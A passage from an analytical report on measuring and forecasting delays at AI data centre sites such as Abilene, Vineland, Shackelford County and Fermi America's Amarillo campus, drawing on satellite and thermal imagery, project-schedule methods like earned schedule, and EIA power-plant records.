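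These errors matter less if the only question is whether a building is on schedule. If a finished building has 80 chillers and its neighbour has 40 of the same type, the neighbour's cooling is half installed, whatever each chiller's exact capacity. Epoch AI used this kind of comparison in January 2026 to judge that Abilene's fourth building had about 80% of its chillers.

### What is running at Abilene

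Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each Abilene building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. Evidence at the site includes the substations, chillers and gas turbines. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, though its current figures for the site work out at 144 MW per building. For all eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, which includes the announced 1.2 GW.

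The six sources agree closely enough that Abilene's design is unlikely to be much smaller than Crusoe claims. But they are not independent of each other, because Crusoe planned the chillers, the power supply and the number of chips to fit together, and published some of the figures itself. All six also describe capacity, so the range would be the same even if none of the buildings were operating.

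Epoch AI has also used subtler clues, such as parked cars, to judge whether a building is running. In an image from 26 September 2025, cars were parked neatly beside the first building, while trucks and construction equipment still stood around the second. An image from 24 March 2026 showed the third and fourth buildings apparently complete, but with fewer cars than at the first two. Epoch AI now takes this as a sign that the third and fourth buildings were still ramping up.

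In mid-April Epoch AI was still counting those two buildings as running. After Oracle's post, it cut the site's total from 0.6 GW to about 0.3 GW, a figure it reached by treating Oracle's 200 MW as IT power and converting it to facility power. Epoch AI's newsletter edition of the report, updated on 23 April, gives the new figure but still describes four of the eight buildings as operational.

Epoch AI has revised its Abilene dates several times, and the revisions below all moved in the same direction:

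| Abilene buildings | Epoch AI's earlier date for operation | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | By 26 September 2025 ("likely") | About 24 December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 April 2026 | About 23 May 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | July 2026 | About 1 November 2026 |

The earlier date for building 2 comes from the caption of a satellite image in Epoch AI's introduction to its data centre hub. The revised date matches the planned completion date in a Texas building filing, and an image from January 2026 is consistent with it. Three revisions at one site are too few to establish a bias, but a bias is plausible because equipment is visible as soon as workers install it, whereas outsiders can't see the weeks of testing and chip installation that follow.

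The date for buildings 3 and 4 may still be too early, since Crusoe reportedly described them as offline in June. The date for building 3 also affects Epoch AI's estimate of 1 November for building 8, which relies on building 3 having taken seven months from a similar stage. Epoch AI counted those seven months to April, but has since revised the date for building 3 to 23 May. Using the revised date makes the interval almost eight months and moves building 8 to about 18 November. If building 3 was still offline in June, the same comparison gives late November at the earliest.

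As of early December 2026, the best-supported figure for Abilene is 618 MW of IT power in six buildings, based on Oracle's statement that it had delivered them. The last two buildings may well be running, because their estimated dates have passed, but no independent source has publicly confirmed this.

Anyone who uses the database to study delays should also know that its dates differ from the dates when the entries were made. The log shows Abilene reaching 618 MW on 10 September, the day of Oracle's earnings call, but the list of changes shows that Epoch AI only made the update on 28 October. Someone who looked up the site in mid-October would have found 421 MW, for four buildings. The timeline does not show this seven-week lag.

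Electricity supply is another reason for caution. Epoch AI defines current IT power as what a facility can draw today. To draw 824 MW for computing, Abilene would need about 1,150 MW in total. Crusoe's gas plant can provide 300 MW of that, so at full load roughly 850 MW would have to come from the grid. The substations look large enough to carry that, but the utility may have agreed to supply less than they can carry. Saxena reports that Crusoe's chief data centre officer, Chris Dolan, said in September that the company was serving the first 1.2 GW of the campus from both the gas plant and the grid. Crusoe was also still waiting for more grid capacity, so it is unclear whether the whole site could run at full load.

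### Vineland

The trackers mostly agreed about what stood on the Abilene site, but two commercial trackers disagreed about whether a building was in use at Vineland, the New Jersey site that DataOne is building for Nebius.

DataOne first promised 25 MW by July 2025, then in June postponed it to August. The chillers for the first 25 MW were in place by about October, and Knuhtsen and colleagues counted that capacity as delivered then. They estimated that the site had roughly 25 MW energised in mid-December and the full 50 MW by the end of February 2026.

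SynMax then flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on 9 March (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026). The first building looked complete, with cooling units all over its roof, but the units were uniformly cold. SynMax expects a working data centre of that size to give off heat that such a camera would clearly show. The second building was still a steel frame, although the industry data that SynMax was checking listed both as operational. SynMax (2026) reported that a second flight on 3 June again found no heat from either building.

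| When | Promised or listed as operational | What observers found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 50 MW | Chillers for 25 MW going onto the roof |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | Second batch of chillers still going in |
| March 2026 | 100 MW | No heat from either building |
| June 2026 | 100 MW | No heat from either building |
| August 2026 | – | At least 45 gas generators running |

SynMax's evidence is more direct than the chiller count. Knuhtsen and colleagues inferred from the installed cooling that 25 MW was energised, but the roof was cold five months later, which makes it doubtful that much equipment was running. Both accounts could be right if DataOne had handed over a building with power but few working chips. A single flight could also miss a small load or coincide with a shutdown. The June flight makes a chance shutdown less likely, but SynMax sells these flights to clients who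 want to know about delays, so it has a commercial interest in startling results.

Footage from outside the tracking business showed activity by late summer. For *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*, Floodlight, a news organisation working with The Guardian, flew its own thermal drone and found dozens of gas generators powering the partly finished site without permits. Engadget's *Microsoft-backed AI data center has been accused of violating federal law* (2026) reports that at least 45 of 62 generators were running at the same time. If both drone operators were right, the site began to use substantial power between early June and late August.

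Nebius has since confirmed that the site is late. UA.News' *Nebius plans to spend $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report from November, reports that Nebius expects to deliver just over half of the capacity meant for Microsoft by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027. Nebius also cut its 2026 revenue forecast by $200 million, to $3 billion, and blamed delays at other companies' sites, including the one in New Jersey. Its shares fell 17%. A company has little reason to invent such news, so this is stronger evidence of a delay than either tracker's report. It doesn't give the number of megawatts in use, because the delivery forecast is a share of Microsoft's order.

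### What heat and power records can add

Thermal images are most useful for catching a false claim that a site is fully running, because a cold roof is hard to reconcile with 50 MW of working chips. A warm roof shows only that something inside is using electricity, which could be equipment under test. SynMax and Floodlight used heat to separate hot equipment from cold, but neither offered a way to convert roof brightness into megawatts. Repeated flights over several weeks would be better than one, but each costs money and requires someone to travel to the site.

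The same thermal cameras can show whether a power plant's turbines are running. The count of gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site relied on ordinary photographs, which did not show how many were on. Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes a later investigation of the Mississippi plant that powers xAI's Colossus 2, where thermal images showed that more than a dozen turbines without state permits were running. Since the plant exists to power the data centre, running turbines suggest that the data centre is drawing power, though some of that power could go elsewhere or replace electricity from the grid.

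Utility statements are good evidence when a site gets most of its power from the grid, because a utility meters what it supplies and is usually not trying to impress the data centre's investors. They are of little use at Vineland, where the electricity company was due to supply only about 5 MW to a campus planned at 300 MW, according to the local radio station New Jersey 101.5. Even perfect utility records would have missed nearly everything the generators were producing. Grid records would show more at Abilene, but an outsider would still have to add the gas plant's output.

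On-site generation makes up for some of that loss because it leaves its own evidence. Cleanview found a Texas permit for a 360 MW power plant at Abilene, and also found that Crusoe had ordered ten turbines in December 2024. Images from September 2025 showed five turbines in place and five more under construction, and by March 2026 the plant looked complete. An outsider can use this evidence to estimate roughly how much power could be available at each stage. Fuel or emissions records could show how much the plant actually produced, if a regulator collects and publishes them.

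A change of power source can also set a site back. At Vineland, DataOne is switching from temporary generators to fuel cells, and a Nebius executive said it was shutting the generators down faster than expected. A site that had power in August may therefore have less a few months later. A tracker that stops checking a building once it is marked operational will miss the change.

None of this evidence identifies who is using the chips, because a chip's electricity use and heat output are the same whether the user is OpenAI or a bank. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the name as speculative, and it describes OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of Fairwater. Even ownership can be uncertain. On 30 October 2026 Epoch AI changed the listed owner of the chips at one Chinese site from VNET, a data centre company, to ByteDance, which it also marked as speculative.

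Some buildings at an AI site may not contain AI chips. Until April 2026, Epoch AI included a tent-like building at Meta's Prometheus site in its count. Then an industry expert who knew the project told Epoch AI that the tent was not for AI, and that five other buildings were not the ones where Meta had installed 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI removed all six, and the site's projected capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

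At Vineland, DataOne runs the site, Nebius provides the computing service and Microsoft buys it. Microsoft could use the chips itself or sell time on them to other companies, whose names would be in Microsoft's own records.

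## Schedule methods borrowed from infrastructure projects

Working out how late a site is requires a record of what the company promised, and when, as well as knowing how much of the site is running. Lenders and governments have tracked delays for decades on power stations and other large projects, where a late opening costs them money. Some of their methods require access that only a contract can give, but outsiders can apply others using satellite images and old press releases.

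### Freezing the plan

A *baseline schedule* is the plan that everyone involved agreed to near the start. Managers freeze it and keep a separate *current schedule*, which holds the actual dates so far and the latest forecast for the remaining work. Slippage is how far the dates in the current schedule fall behind those in the baseline.

The *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) explains what makes a schedule trustworthy. It was published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Gene Dodaro, GAO's head at the time, wanted schedules to be "comprehensive, well-constructed, credible and controlled", as quoted by MPUG, a website for project managers. The guide recommends setting the baseline promptly, typically three to six months after the contract award, and writing down the assumptions behind it. Managers should then revise the baseline only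 if the project's scope changes or they formally decide to replan.

Before the 2010 census, the Census Bureau controlled changes to its schedule well. Its staff updated the status of more than 1,300 activities in an average week, but senior managers had to approve any change to the schedule itself, even the correction of a known error. On federal construction contracts, the contractor has to submit a baseline schedule for acceptance before progress payments begin, according to SmartPM's *Baseline Schedule vs Updated Schedule*, a software vendor's guide.

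Each update needs a *status date*, which separates what has happened from what is still a forecast. Reviewers cannot measure slippage if a schedule records future dates as actual ones. GAO found an Air Force schedule labelled November 2009 that listed "actual" start dates in December, February and April. A baggage screening programme at US airports listed future dates as the actual start and finish of 43 activities.

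Replacing the frozen plan with a new one is called *rebaselining*. It normally erases the recorded delays, so GAO thinks it should be rare. A company that announces a new opening date is rebaselining publicly, and it needs no one's approval. If Crusoe finishes all eight Abilene buildings at the end of December 2026, it will have met the date it gave in March 2026 but will be about six months behind the date it gave a year earlier. Someone who kept only the latest announcement would record no delay.

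Some changes of plan are not delays. Epoch AI reported in April that OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then moved the extra capacity to other sites. That reduced the scope of OpenAI's project, so counting the missing 900 MW as late would be unfair. Project Jupiter's switch from turbines to fuel cells is a harder case, but it still needs gas, so August 2026 is still the right baseline for the pipeline.

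A press release is a weaker baseline than a contract schedule, because a company may announce a date before planning the work in detail. But it is often the only baseline outsiders can get, and investors act on it. The exact wording matters, and GAO asks teams to define "start" and "finish" in advance, since a finish date could mean that all work has stopped or only that the next activity can begin. For example, the developer Vantage promised the first building of its Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, for late 2026. Epoch AI notes that this is when the tenant receives the building, which may be well before the data centre is fully operational.

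### The lender's engineer

Banks usually release construction loans in stages as the work progresses. To avoid relying on the builder's word, they use an *independent engineer*, a technical consultant who reviews the plans before the loan is agreed, visits the site during construction and certifies completed milestones. Project Finance Blog lists the engineer's technical review as one of at least four checks lenders make on a construction contract.

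The engineer works for the lenders. In a standard clause from loans to biofuel companies, listed in the contract database Law Insider, the lenders' agent (the bank that acts for all of them) hires the engineer. The borrower usually pays the fees as part of the cost of the loan, but the lenders choose the engineer and receive the reports. The contracts normally let the engineer enter the site, inspect the work and the records, and watch the final tests.

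In the biofuel loans, the engineer has to report that the plans and contracts will give the finished plant enough gas, electricity, water and wastewater treatment. If Project Jupiter's lenders have a similar clause, their engineer should have looked into the pipeline's route across state land long before the public learned of the problem.

These reports can delay funding. One clause in Law Insider's *Final Borrowing Certificate Sample Clauses* requires the borrower to send a certificate to both the agent and the engineer at least five business days before requesting the funds. The engineer may also have to check paperwork that has little to do with construction. A clause in Law Insider's *Certificate of the Independent Engineer* requires the engineer to confirm that the project's financial projections use the agreed assumptions about revenue and fuel prices.

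Contracts also make the builder pay damages for delay. Simpson Thacher, a law firm, explains that these normally cover at least the interest and repayments due on the loan while the project is late. The contract usually caps them, together with damages for poor performance, at 20–40% of the contract price, and a builder that has reached the cap has less reason to hurry. The lenders and their engineer have the final say over any plan to fix the problem.

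An independent engineer at Abilene could settle most of the disagreements between trackers about which buildings have power, but the engineer's reports go to the lenders, who rarely publish them. A building can also be ready for its tenant and start earning rent before anyone installs the chips, so the reports may leave out chip installation, which is what an AI forecaster most wants to know about.

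### Earned value and earned schedule

Project managers use *earned value* to measure how far an unfinished project is behind its plan. The planned value (PV) is the work that should be finished by a given date, and the earned value (EV) is the work actually finished by then. Managers usually express both in budgeted money, but for a campus of identical buildings, counting buildings is enough.

Schedule performance index = EV / PV

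Schedule variance = EV − PV

Suppose a company promises eight buildings over 16 months, one every two months. At month 10 it should have finished five, but it has finished only three. The index is 3/5 = 0.6 and the variance is −2 buildings. An index below 1 means the project is behind schedule.

The index returns to 1 at completion, however late the project is, and the variance returns to zero. *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* explains this serious flaw. The planned value stops rising at the planned end date, when every building should be finished, but the earned value keeps rising until it reaches the same total.

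The same thing happens with Abilene if the baseline is Crusoe's original date of mid-2026 for all eight buildings. Epoch AI counted four running in late July, which gives an index of 4/8 = 0.5. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six, which raises the index to 0.75. The index will reach 1 when the last two open, even if that is in 2028.

*Earned schedule* fixes this by measuring progress in time. It is the month by which the work finished so far was due. In the example, the three buildings finished by month 10 were due by month 6, so the project has an earned schedule of 6 months.

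Time-based index = earned schedule / actual time = 6/10 = 0.6

Projected duration = planned duration / time-based index = 16/0.6 ≈ 27 months

The project is therefore heading for a delay of about 11 months. If the builder keeps up the same pace, the two indexes begin to differ after the planned end date:

| Month | Buildings finished | Buildings planned | Ordinary index | Earned schedule | Time-based index |
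|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 6 months | 0.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 12 months | 0.6 |
| About 27 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 16 months | 0.6 |

Some evidence suggests that this gives better forecasts. *Refining earned schedule* cites a 2007 comparison by Vanhoucke and Vandevoorde in which an earned schedule method predicted project durations better than competing methods.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst treats unfinished buildings. Suppose two more buildings in the example have roofs, and the analyst counts each as half finished without changing the plan to match. The earned value rises from 3 to 4, the earned schedule becomes 8 months and the projected duration falls to 20 months. The projected delay drops from 11 months to 4, although nothing on the site has changed. Such guesses can mislead because, as GAO points out, an activity can use up 80% of its time with only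 10% of the work done. Counting only finished buildings gives a harsher result but is much harder to manipulate.

A single index also doesn't show which part of the work is late. GAO's example is a house whose builders start digging the sewer three days late and then need 32 more hours of work than planned. This uses up the four days the sewer had to spare, so any further delay to it would hold up the whole house. A late substation can likewise use up its spare time and hold up a data centre campus. It doesn't affect the number of finished shells, so the index may not show the delay until the buildings are ready and have no power.

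Another problem for outsiders is that most announcements give only an end date. Crusoe never published a date for each Abilene building, so anyone calculating its earned schedule would have to assume how the company meant to space the dates.

### Forecasting from past build times

Earned schedule depends on a project's own record, so it can't be used at a site where no work has been finished. *Reference-class forecasting* uses the record of other projects instead. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, developed it as a practical way to correct planners' optimism about their own work. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how long each took, and starts from the distribution of those times before considering what is special about the new project.

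Project plans tend to be optimistic. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports Flyvbjerg's finding that 91.5% of projects exceed their budget, their schedule or both. About 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and those projects overrun by 447% on average. The IT figures are for cost, but build times may have a similar long tail. If so, a forecaster who leaves it out will underestimate the chance of very long delays.

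Let F(x) be the share of past projects that finished within x months. If a site is still unfinished after t months, the projects that took less time than that are no longer a guide. The chance that it finishes by month d is

[F(d) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

The denominator is the share of past projects that were also unfinished at month t, and the numerator is the share that then finished by month d.

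Epoch AI's introduction to its data centre hub gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years, or about 12 to 43 months, from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power among the sites it had tracked by November 2025. It's not possible to tell from the range alone how build times are distributed, so the simplest assumption is that they are spread evenly across it. The share of sites that reach 1 GW within x months is then F(x) = (x − 12)/31, for x between 12 and 43.

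Land clearing at Project Jupiter began in October 2025, so December 2026 is month 14. June 2027, the end of the half-year in Oracle's guidance, is month 20, and December 2028 is month 38. The chance of reaching 1 GW by June 2027 is

(8/31 − 2/31) / (1 − 2/31) = 6/29 ≈ 21%

The same calculation gives 24/29, or about 83%, for December 2028. A second version of F allows for a long tail by assuming that one project in five takes more than 43 months:

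| Assumed build times | 1 GW by June 2027 | 1 GW by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 12 to 43 months | 21% | 83% |
| The same, but one project in five takes longer | 16% | 65% |

The tail matters most for a site that is already very late. With the even spread, a site still short of 1 GW at month 36 has an 86% chance of reaching it in the next six months, because that assumption leaves little probability for later dates. With the tail, the chance is 41%.

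The figure for June 2027 is clearly too high either way, because the site still lacks an air permit and a gas pipeline. Past build times are a sensible starting point for a forecast, but they leave out the best evidence about this site. The 83% for December 2028 is more useful, because the filings are much less informative about what will happen that far ahead.

Epoch AI's range also included forecast build times for sites that it expected to reach 1 GW in 2026. It forecast that Meta's Prometheus would do so in May, but now lists the site at 676 MW of IT power, or about 811 MW for the whole facility at its usual peak PUE for large cloud companies. The forecast build time for Prometheus was therefore too short.

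Dates for individual milestones can contain assumptions too. In Epoch AI's study of build times, a building counts as operational 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. That is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to fit out a building and install racks, but a forecaster who treats the resulting dates as observations will underestimate how much build times vary.

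SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) has a larger sample, covering 138 projects that were due to open in the United States in 2025. For each project, SynMax recorded the dates of land clearing, the first structure and the end of construction. It found that the median project took five months less than older planning models assume. Based on these figures, a forecaster who relies on build times from before 2025 would predict completion dates that are too late for new sites. SynMax also sells clients an earliest, median and latest date for individual sites.

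SynMax's medians exclude extreme delays and Meta's record-breaking tents, where the company installed chips before the permanent building was ready, but its analysis of the range includes them. That is reasonable, since a few outliers hardly move a median. SynMax's conclusion that large campuses no longer take longer to build than small ones is weaker, because large campuses made up 94% of its sample, leaving only about eight other projects for comparison.

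The sample includes only projects that broke ground. When SynMax first compiled its list for 2026, nearly 600 projects totalling over 30 GW had stated opening dates that year. By April, SynMax expected about 200 projects totalling about 10 GW to open in 2026. Some of the others may open later, but for a site that is still an empty field, whether construction starts at all may matter more than how long it takes.

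Choosing the reference class is partly a matter of judgement. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that xAI took six months to reach 200 MW at Colossus 2, while companies such as Oracle and Crusoe took about 15 months at comparable sites. Including xAI makes fast construction look more likely, which is misleading for a site that has to wait for a grid connection. Build times can also vary a lot within one company. Meta had the fastest project in SynMax's sample, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's.

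If gas turbines or grid connections are scarcer now than when developers built earlier sites, forecasts based on those sites will tend to predict completion too early.

### What power plants report every month

Forecasters of power plant openings have better data. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys developers about every planned generating unit of at least 1 MW. Its annual form, EIA-860, covers most units due within five years, and coal and nuclear units due within ten. A monthly update, Form 860M, covers those due within 12 months. Developers report each unit's current expected opening date and whether it is in planning, permitting, construction or testing. EIA started the monthly survey in 2005, and anyone can compare editions to see when a date moved.

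EIA (2018) used these records to check the plans for 2017. Developers had expected to open 25.1 GW of capacity that year, and 19.7 GW of it, or 78%, opened as scheduled. They postponed almost all the rest to 2018 or later rather than cancelling it. Wind farms did better, at 86%. For the most common type of large gas plant, 7.5 GW of the planned 10.1 GW opened within the year, or about 74%, so data centres that depend on new gas plants could be delayed too.

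Early and late projects can cancel out in a total, so totals can look more accurate than the individual dates behind them. The capacity that developers expected for 2014, for example, was within 1% of what they installed. Forecasts further ahead were much less accurate. Over 2014–2017, developers opened more than 10 GW that nobody had reported at the end of 2013. A nuclear unit in Tennessee due in 2015 opened in June 2016, and by 2018 two nuclear projects due in 2017 had no firm date. Data centre companies often announce dates two or three years ahead, so the 78% for plants due within a year probably overstates the share of data centres that will open on time.

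Solar farms have the most detailed record of delays. Developers delayed an average of 23% of planned solar capacity in 2022 and 19% in 2023 (EIA, *U.S. electric power sector reported fewer delays for new solar capacity projects*, 2024). The share peaked at 33% in December 2022 (CleanTechnica, *U.S. Electric Power Sector Reported Fewer Delays for New Solar Capacity Projects*, 2024) and was about 20% in the third quarter of 2025 (EIA, *Fewer U.S. solar projects are reporting delays in their expected online date*, 2025).

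These percentages measure how much capacity reported a delay, not how late it finally opened. The real pattern is milder than if a random fifth of projects slipped every month, which would leave only about 7% without a delay after a year. Many delays come during late construction or testing and typically last only a month or two. In 2022, when supply was tighter, most delays were for six months or less, according to T&D World's *Utility-Scale Solar Power Projects See Delays, DOE Reports*. Less than 1% of planned solar capacity is cancelled in a typical month.

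Form 860M still relies on developers' expectations, which tend to be optimistic. In January 2024 developers planned to open more than 36 GW of solar capacity by the end of the year, but they installed 31 GW. SynMax's *Evaluating EIA-860M Performance* compared the May and August editions and found a similar shortfall, although some solar plants had opened early. The form's great advantage is that earlier editions remain public, so a developer cannot quietly replace an old date.

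Data centres seem to have no equivalent of Form 860M. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* states that they have "no equivalent regulatory reporting". SynMax sells a substitute, so it has an interest in saying so, but the records for Project Jupiter fit the claim. Its dates come from a stormwater permit, a pipeline contract and an earnings call, and each refers to a different milestone. In a data centre version of the form, every developer would need to report the same milestones, such as the first day a building draws power and the day its chips are ready for use. For now, outsiders have to build their own baseline by saving each announcement on the day it appears.

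## How announced data centre dates have held up

Because data centres have no public register like Form 860M, much of the evidence on whether they open on time comes from companies that sell tracking data. In 2026 SynMax published a test of its forecasts that also gives an overall rate of delay.

### SynMax's test of its own forecasts

SynMax later checked a list, saved on 8 September 2025, of 168 data centre projects due to open by 30 June 2026. The dates came from IIR Energy, an industry data company and SynMax's partner. The projects totalled 11 GW, and SynMax counted 5.5 GW of that as opening on time, so half of the capacity due within ten months was late. The equivalent figure for the power plants that EIA checked in 2017 was 22%.

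SynMax then grouped the projects by how their stated dates compared with its own earliest and median dates. What it calls a "successfully identified" project appears to be one that missed its stated date:

| Stated opening date | Projects | Projects that were late | Capacity | Capacity that was late | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 92% | 2.2 GW | 99% | 282 days |
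| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 79% | 3.3 GW | 79% | 106 days |
| Before its median date | 100 | 66% | 7.5 GW | 69% | 192 days |

The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that every project would be late, without checking any images, would have been right for about half the capacity. SynMax's forecasts roughly doubled that success rate for the 12 projects with the most ambitious dates and improved on it less for the others. The 99% is also weighted by capacity, so it is barely affected by the one project of the 12 that opened on time, which was only 30 MW.

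Twelve projects are too few to measure the rate precisely. If their delays were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of such projects that miss their dates would run from about 62% to almost 100%. That whole range is above half, so SynMax's earliest date seems useful for spotting unrealistic promises. But delays are not independent when projects share a developer or wait for the same equipment, so the real uncertainty is larger.

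The groups in the table also overlap. Going by the labels, the 12 and the 39 should together be all the projects due before SynMax's median date, which makes 51 projects with 5.5 GW. But SynMax counts 100 projects with 7.5 GW. It doesn't explain the difference, though a 90-day allowance in its definitions may be the reason. If the 100 include the 51, then 24 of the remaining 49 projects were late, which is no better than chance.

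About 5.5 GW was late in total, and 5.2 GW of that belonged to the 100 projects whose dates SynMax did not consider realistic. The other 68 projects had 3.5 GW between them, of which only about 0.3 GW was late. These are differences between rounded numbers, but they suggest that companies delivered roughly nine-tenths of the capacity in those 68 projects on time. SynMax does not mention this result, though it may be the most useful one.

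The test that SynMax calls a "ground-truth validation" uses reported start dates as its outcomes. These usually give only the quarter and can be wrong. At Vineland, SynMax found cold roofs on two buildings that industry data listed as operational. If the outcome data contain similar mistakes, more than half of the 11 GW was late.

The total was much more accurate than the individual dates. About 10 GW opened across the whole market by June 2026, including 5.3 GW from projects added to the database after September. SynMax's figures are slightly inconsistent, since this leaves 4.7 GW for the listed projects, not 5.5 GW. Taking the 11 GW at face value would have overestimated the total by about 10%, while halving it to allow for delays would have underestimated it by 45%.

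### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the world's data centre projects due that year could face delays. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline found 5 GW under construction and up to 11 GW with no sign of construction. Projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so developers would have to build the 11 GW much faster than usual to open it in 2026. Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, though its database listed only nine cancellations.

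Knuhtsen and colleagues trace how coverage of Sightline's data then changed. Bloomberg used the data on 1 April in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts, and within days other outlets were claiming that half of all data centres had been cancelled. The underlying figures also differ between accounts. In Axios's account, which describes the figures as worldwide, construction had started on 31% of the capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite 5 GW out of 12 GW, or 42%, for the United States.

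Later in April the Financial Times used SynMax's satellite data to estimate that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) relays the findings and the companies' denials. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule". Oracle said every site it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same of its site in Milam County, Texas, where images showed only one building under construction. But construction executives reported shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

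The companies gave no dates in their denials, and the satellite-based 40% figure was a forecast made with more than eight months of the year left, so neither refutes the other.

SynMax's competitor SemiAnalysis replied in June in an article by Knuhtsen and colleagues, who argued that Sightline's list contained too many speculative projects and missed much of the real construction. Over the previous six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies in North America build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers rent out.

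Some announced data centres appear to have been speculative. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, with its first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and a customer. A forecaster should not have counted on either site, so their failure to appear is weak evidence of how fast the industry builds.

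The trackers disagree in the same way about local opposition. Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for state moratoriums in one month and expects them to cause delays and cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that moratoriums mostly affect places where little is under way. Maine, for example, nearly banned data centres statewide but had less than 5 MW planned. But they accept that opposition can slow a well-financed project, citing Project Jupiter.

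SemiAnalysis's steady forecast is weaker evidence than its examples. A forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong, and delays at some sites can cancel out faster progress at others. SemiAnalysis also claims to have "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. The article appeared in June, so it could show only that SemiAnalysis agreed with CoreWeave's own guidance.

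### How the denominator changes the rate

A small invented example shows how both sides could look at the same sites and report very different delay rates. Suppose companies have announced eight projects for 2026:

- Experienced builders are working on four data centres of 250 MW each. One is late.
- New developers are working on two data centres of 100 MW each. Both are late.
- Two more companies have announced campuses of 900 MW each, with a first phase of 50 MW due in 2026. Neither has started work, so both will be late.

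| What the analyst counts | Late projects | Late capacity | Delay rate by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything announced, at full campus size | 5 of 8 | 2,250 of 3,000 MW | 75% |
| Everything announced, but only the phases due in 2026 | 5 of 8 | 550 of 1,300 MW | 42% |
| Only projects under construction | 3 of 6 | 450 of 1,200 MW | 38% |
| Only projects by experienced builders | 1 of 4 | 250 of 1,000 MW | 25% |

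Counting only the capacity that the companies promised for 2026 lowers the rate from 75% to 42%. Knuhtsen and colleagues found a case of later capacity being included in San Marcos, Texas, where the developer Cloudburst plans a 1.2 GW campus. Cloudburst promised only 50 MW for 2026, but some public estimates list the entire 1.2 GW for that year. An analyst who uses those estimates would overstate the campus's delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

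Which projects to count depends on the question. Someone judging how far to trust a press release should count every announced project, including those where nothing has been built, while a forecast of how much computing capacity will exist next year should give most weight to sites under construction.

Leaving out speculative projects is reasonable only if the analyst decides which ones they are before the deadline. Otherwise, the analyst can call any project that fails speculative afterwards, which makes the delay rate look low. SemiAnalysis says it keeps improbable projects out of its near-term forecasts, but only customers can see its full list, so outsiders can't check when it removed each project.

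### Shackelford County

Shackelford County, Texas, is one of the sites in the Financial Times report. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* reports that Vantage announced the $25 billion campus, with ten data centres and 1.4 GW of capacity, in August 2025. The first building was due in late 2026.

Sources give different dates for the start of work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates the start of land clearing to August 2025, and Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* dates it to September. Data Center Map's *Vantage Frontier Campus (Stargate Shackelford)*, an industry directory entry, gives 15 December as the date Vantage broke ground. The December date may refer to a ceremony or to the first building work. Counting from December rather than August would make the eventual build time look about four months shorter.

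Satellite images from early April 2026 showed six cleared plots at Vantage's 1.4 GW site, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building could possibly be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Tom's Hardware describes the whole project as due in the second half of 2026, which would put the site far behind schedule. If Vantage promised only the first of ten equal buildings by then, or about 140 MW, SynMax's forecast implies a delay of perhaps a few months.

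Epoch AI listed no power in use at the site in July. Around June, it forecast the first 310,000 H100-equivalents for 1 January 2027. That is about 9% of the campus's planned computing capacity, or roughly one building. Cleanview's profile describes several buildings going up, so construction has probably progressed since April.

As of early December 2026, Vantage could still meet its date by handing over one building, even if no chips were running inside it. Running the chips will require power, and Cleanview found no public plans to connect the campus to the grid, so the site's own gas engines will have to be ready in time.

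### Fermi America

Fermi America's site in Amarillo, Texas, is a much clearer case of delay. The company raised $746 million on the stock market in October 2025 to build what it claimed would be the world's largest data centre. It told investors that the first million square feet would open by April 2026 and the site would generate 1 GW by the end of that year. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) compares those promises with satellite images.

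Workers began clearing land in October 2025. In February 2026 Fermi's chief executive, Toby Neugebauer, said the company had finished its first phase so fast that it had paused construction while waiting for an air permit. Fermi announced the permit on 25 February, but images from April look essentially the same as those from February. Fermi's website described the first phase of construction as complete, although Cleanview's tracker showed that the company had not started its first buildings.

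Fermi's main problem was that it had no tenant. In November 2025 it announced a $150 million funding agreement with an unnamed prospective tenant. The tenant pulled out the following month, and Fermi's share price fell 34%. On 30 March the finance chief told investors that Fermi would not spend heavily on construction until it had a tenant. Neugebauer left on 17 April.

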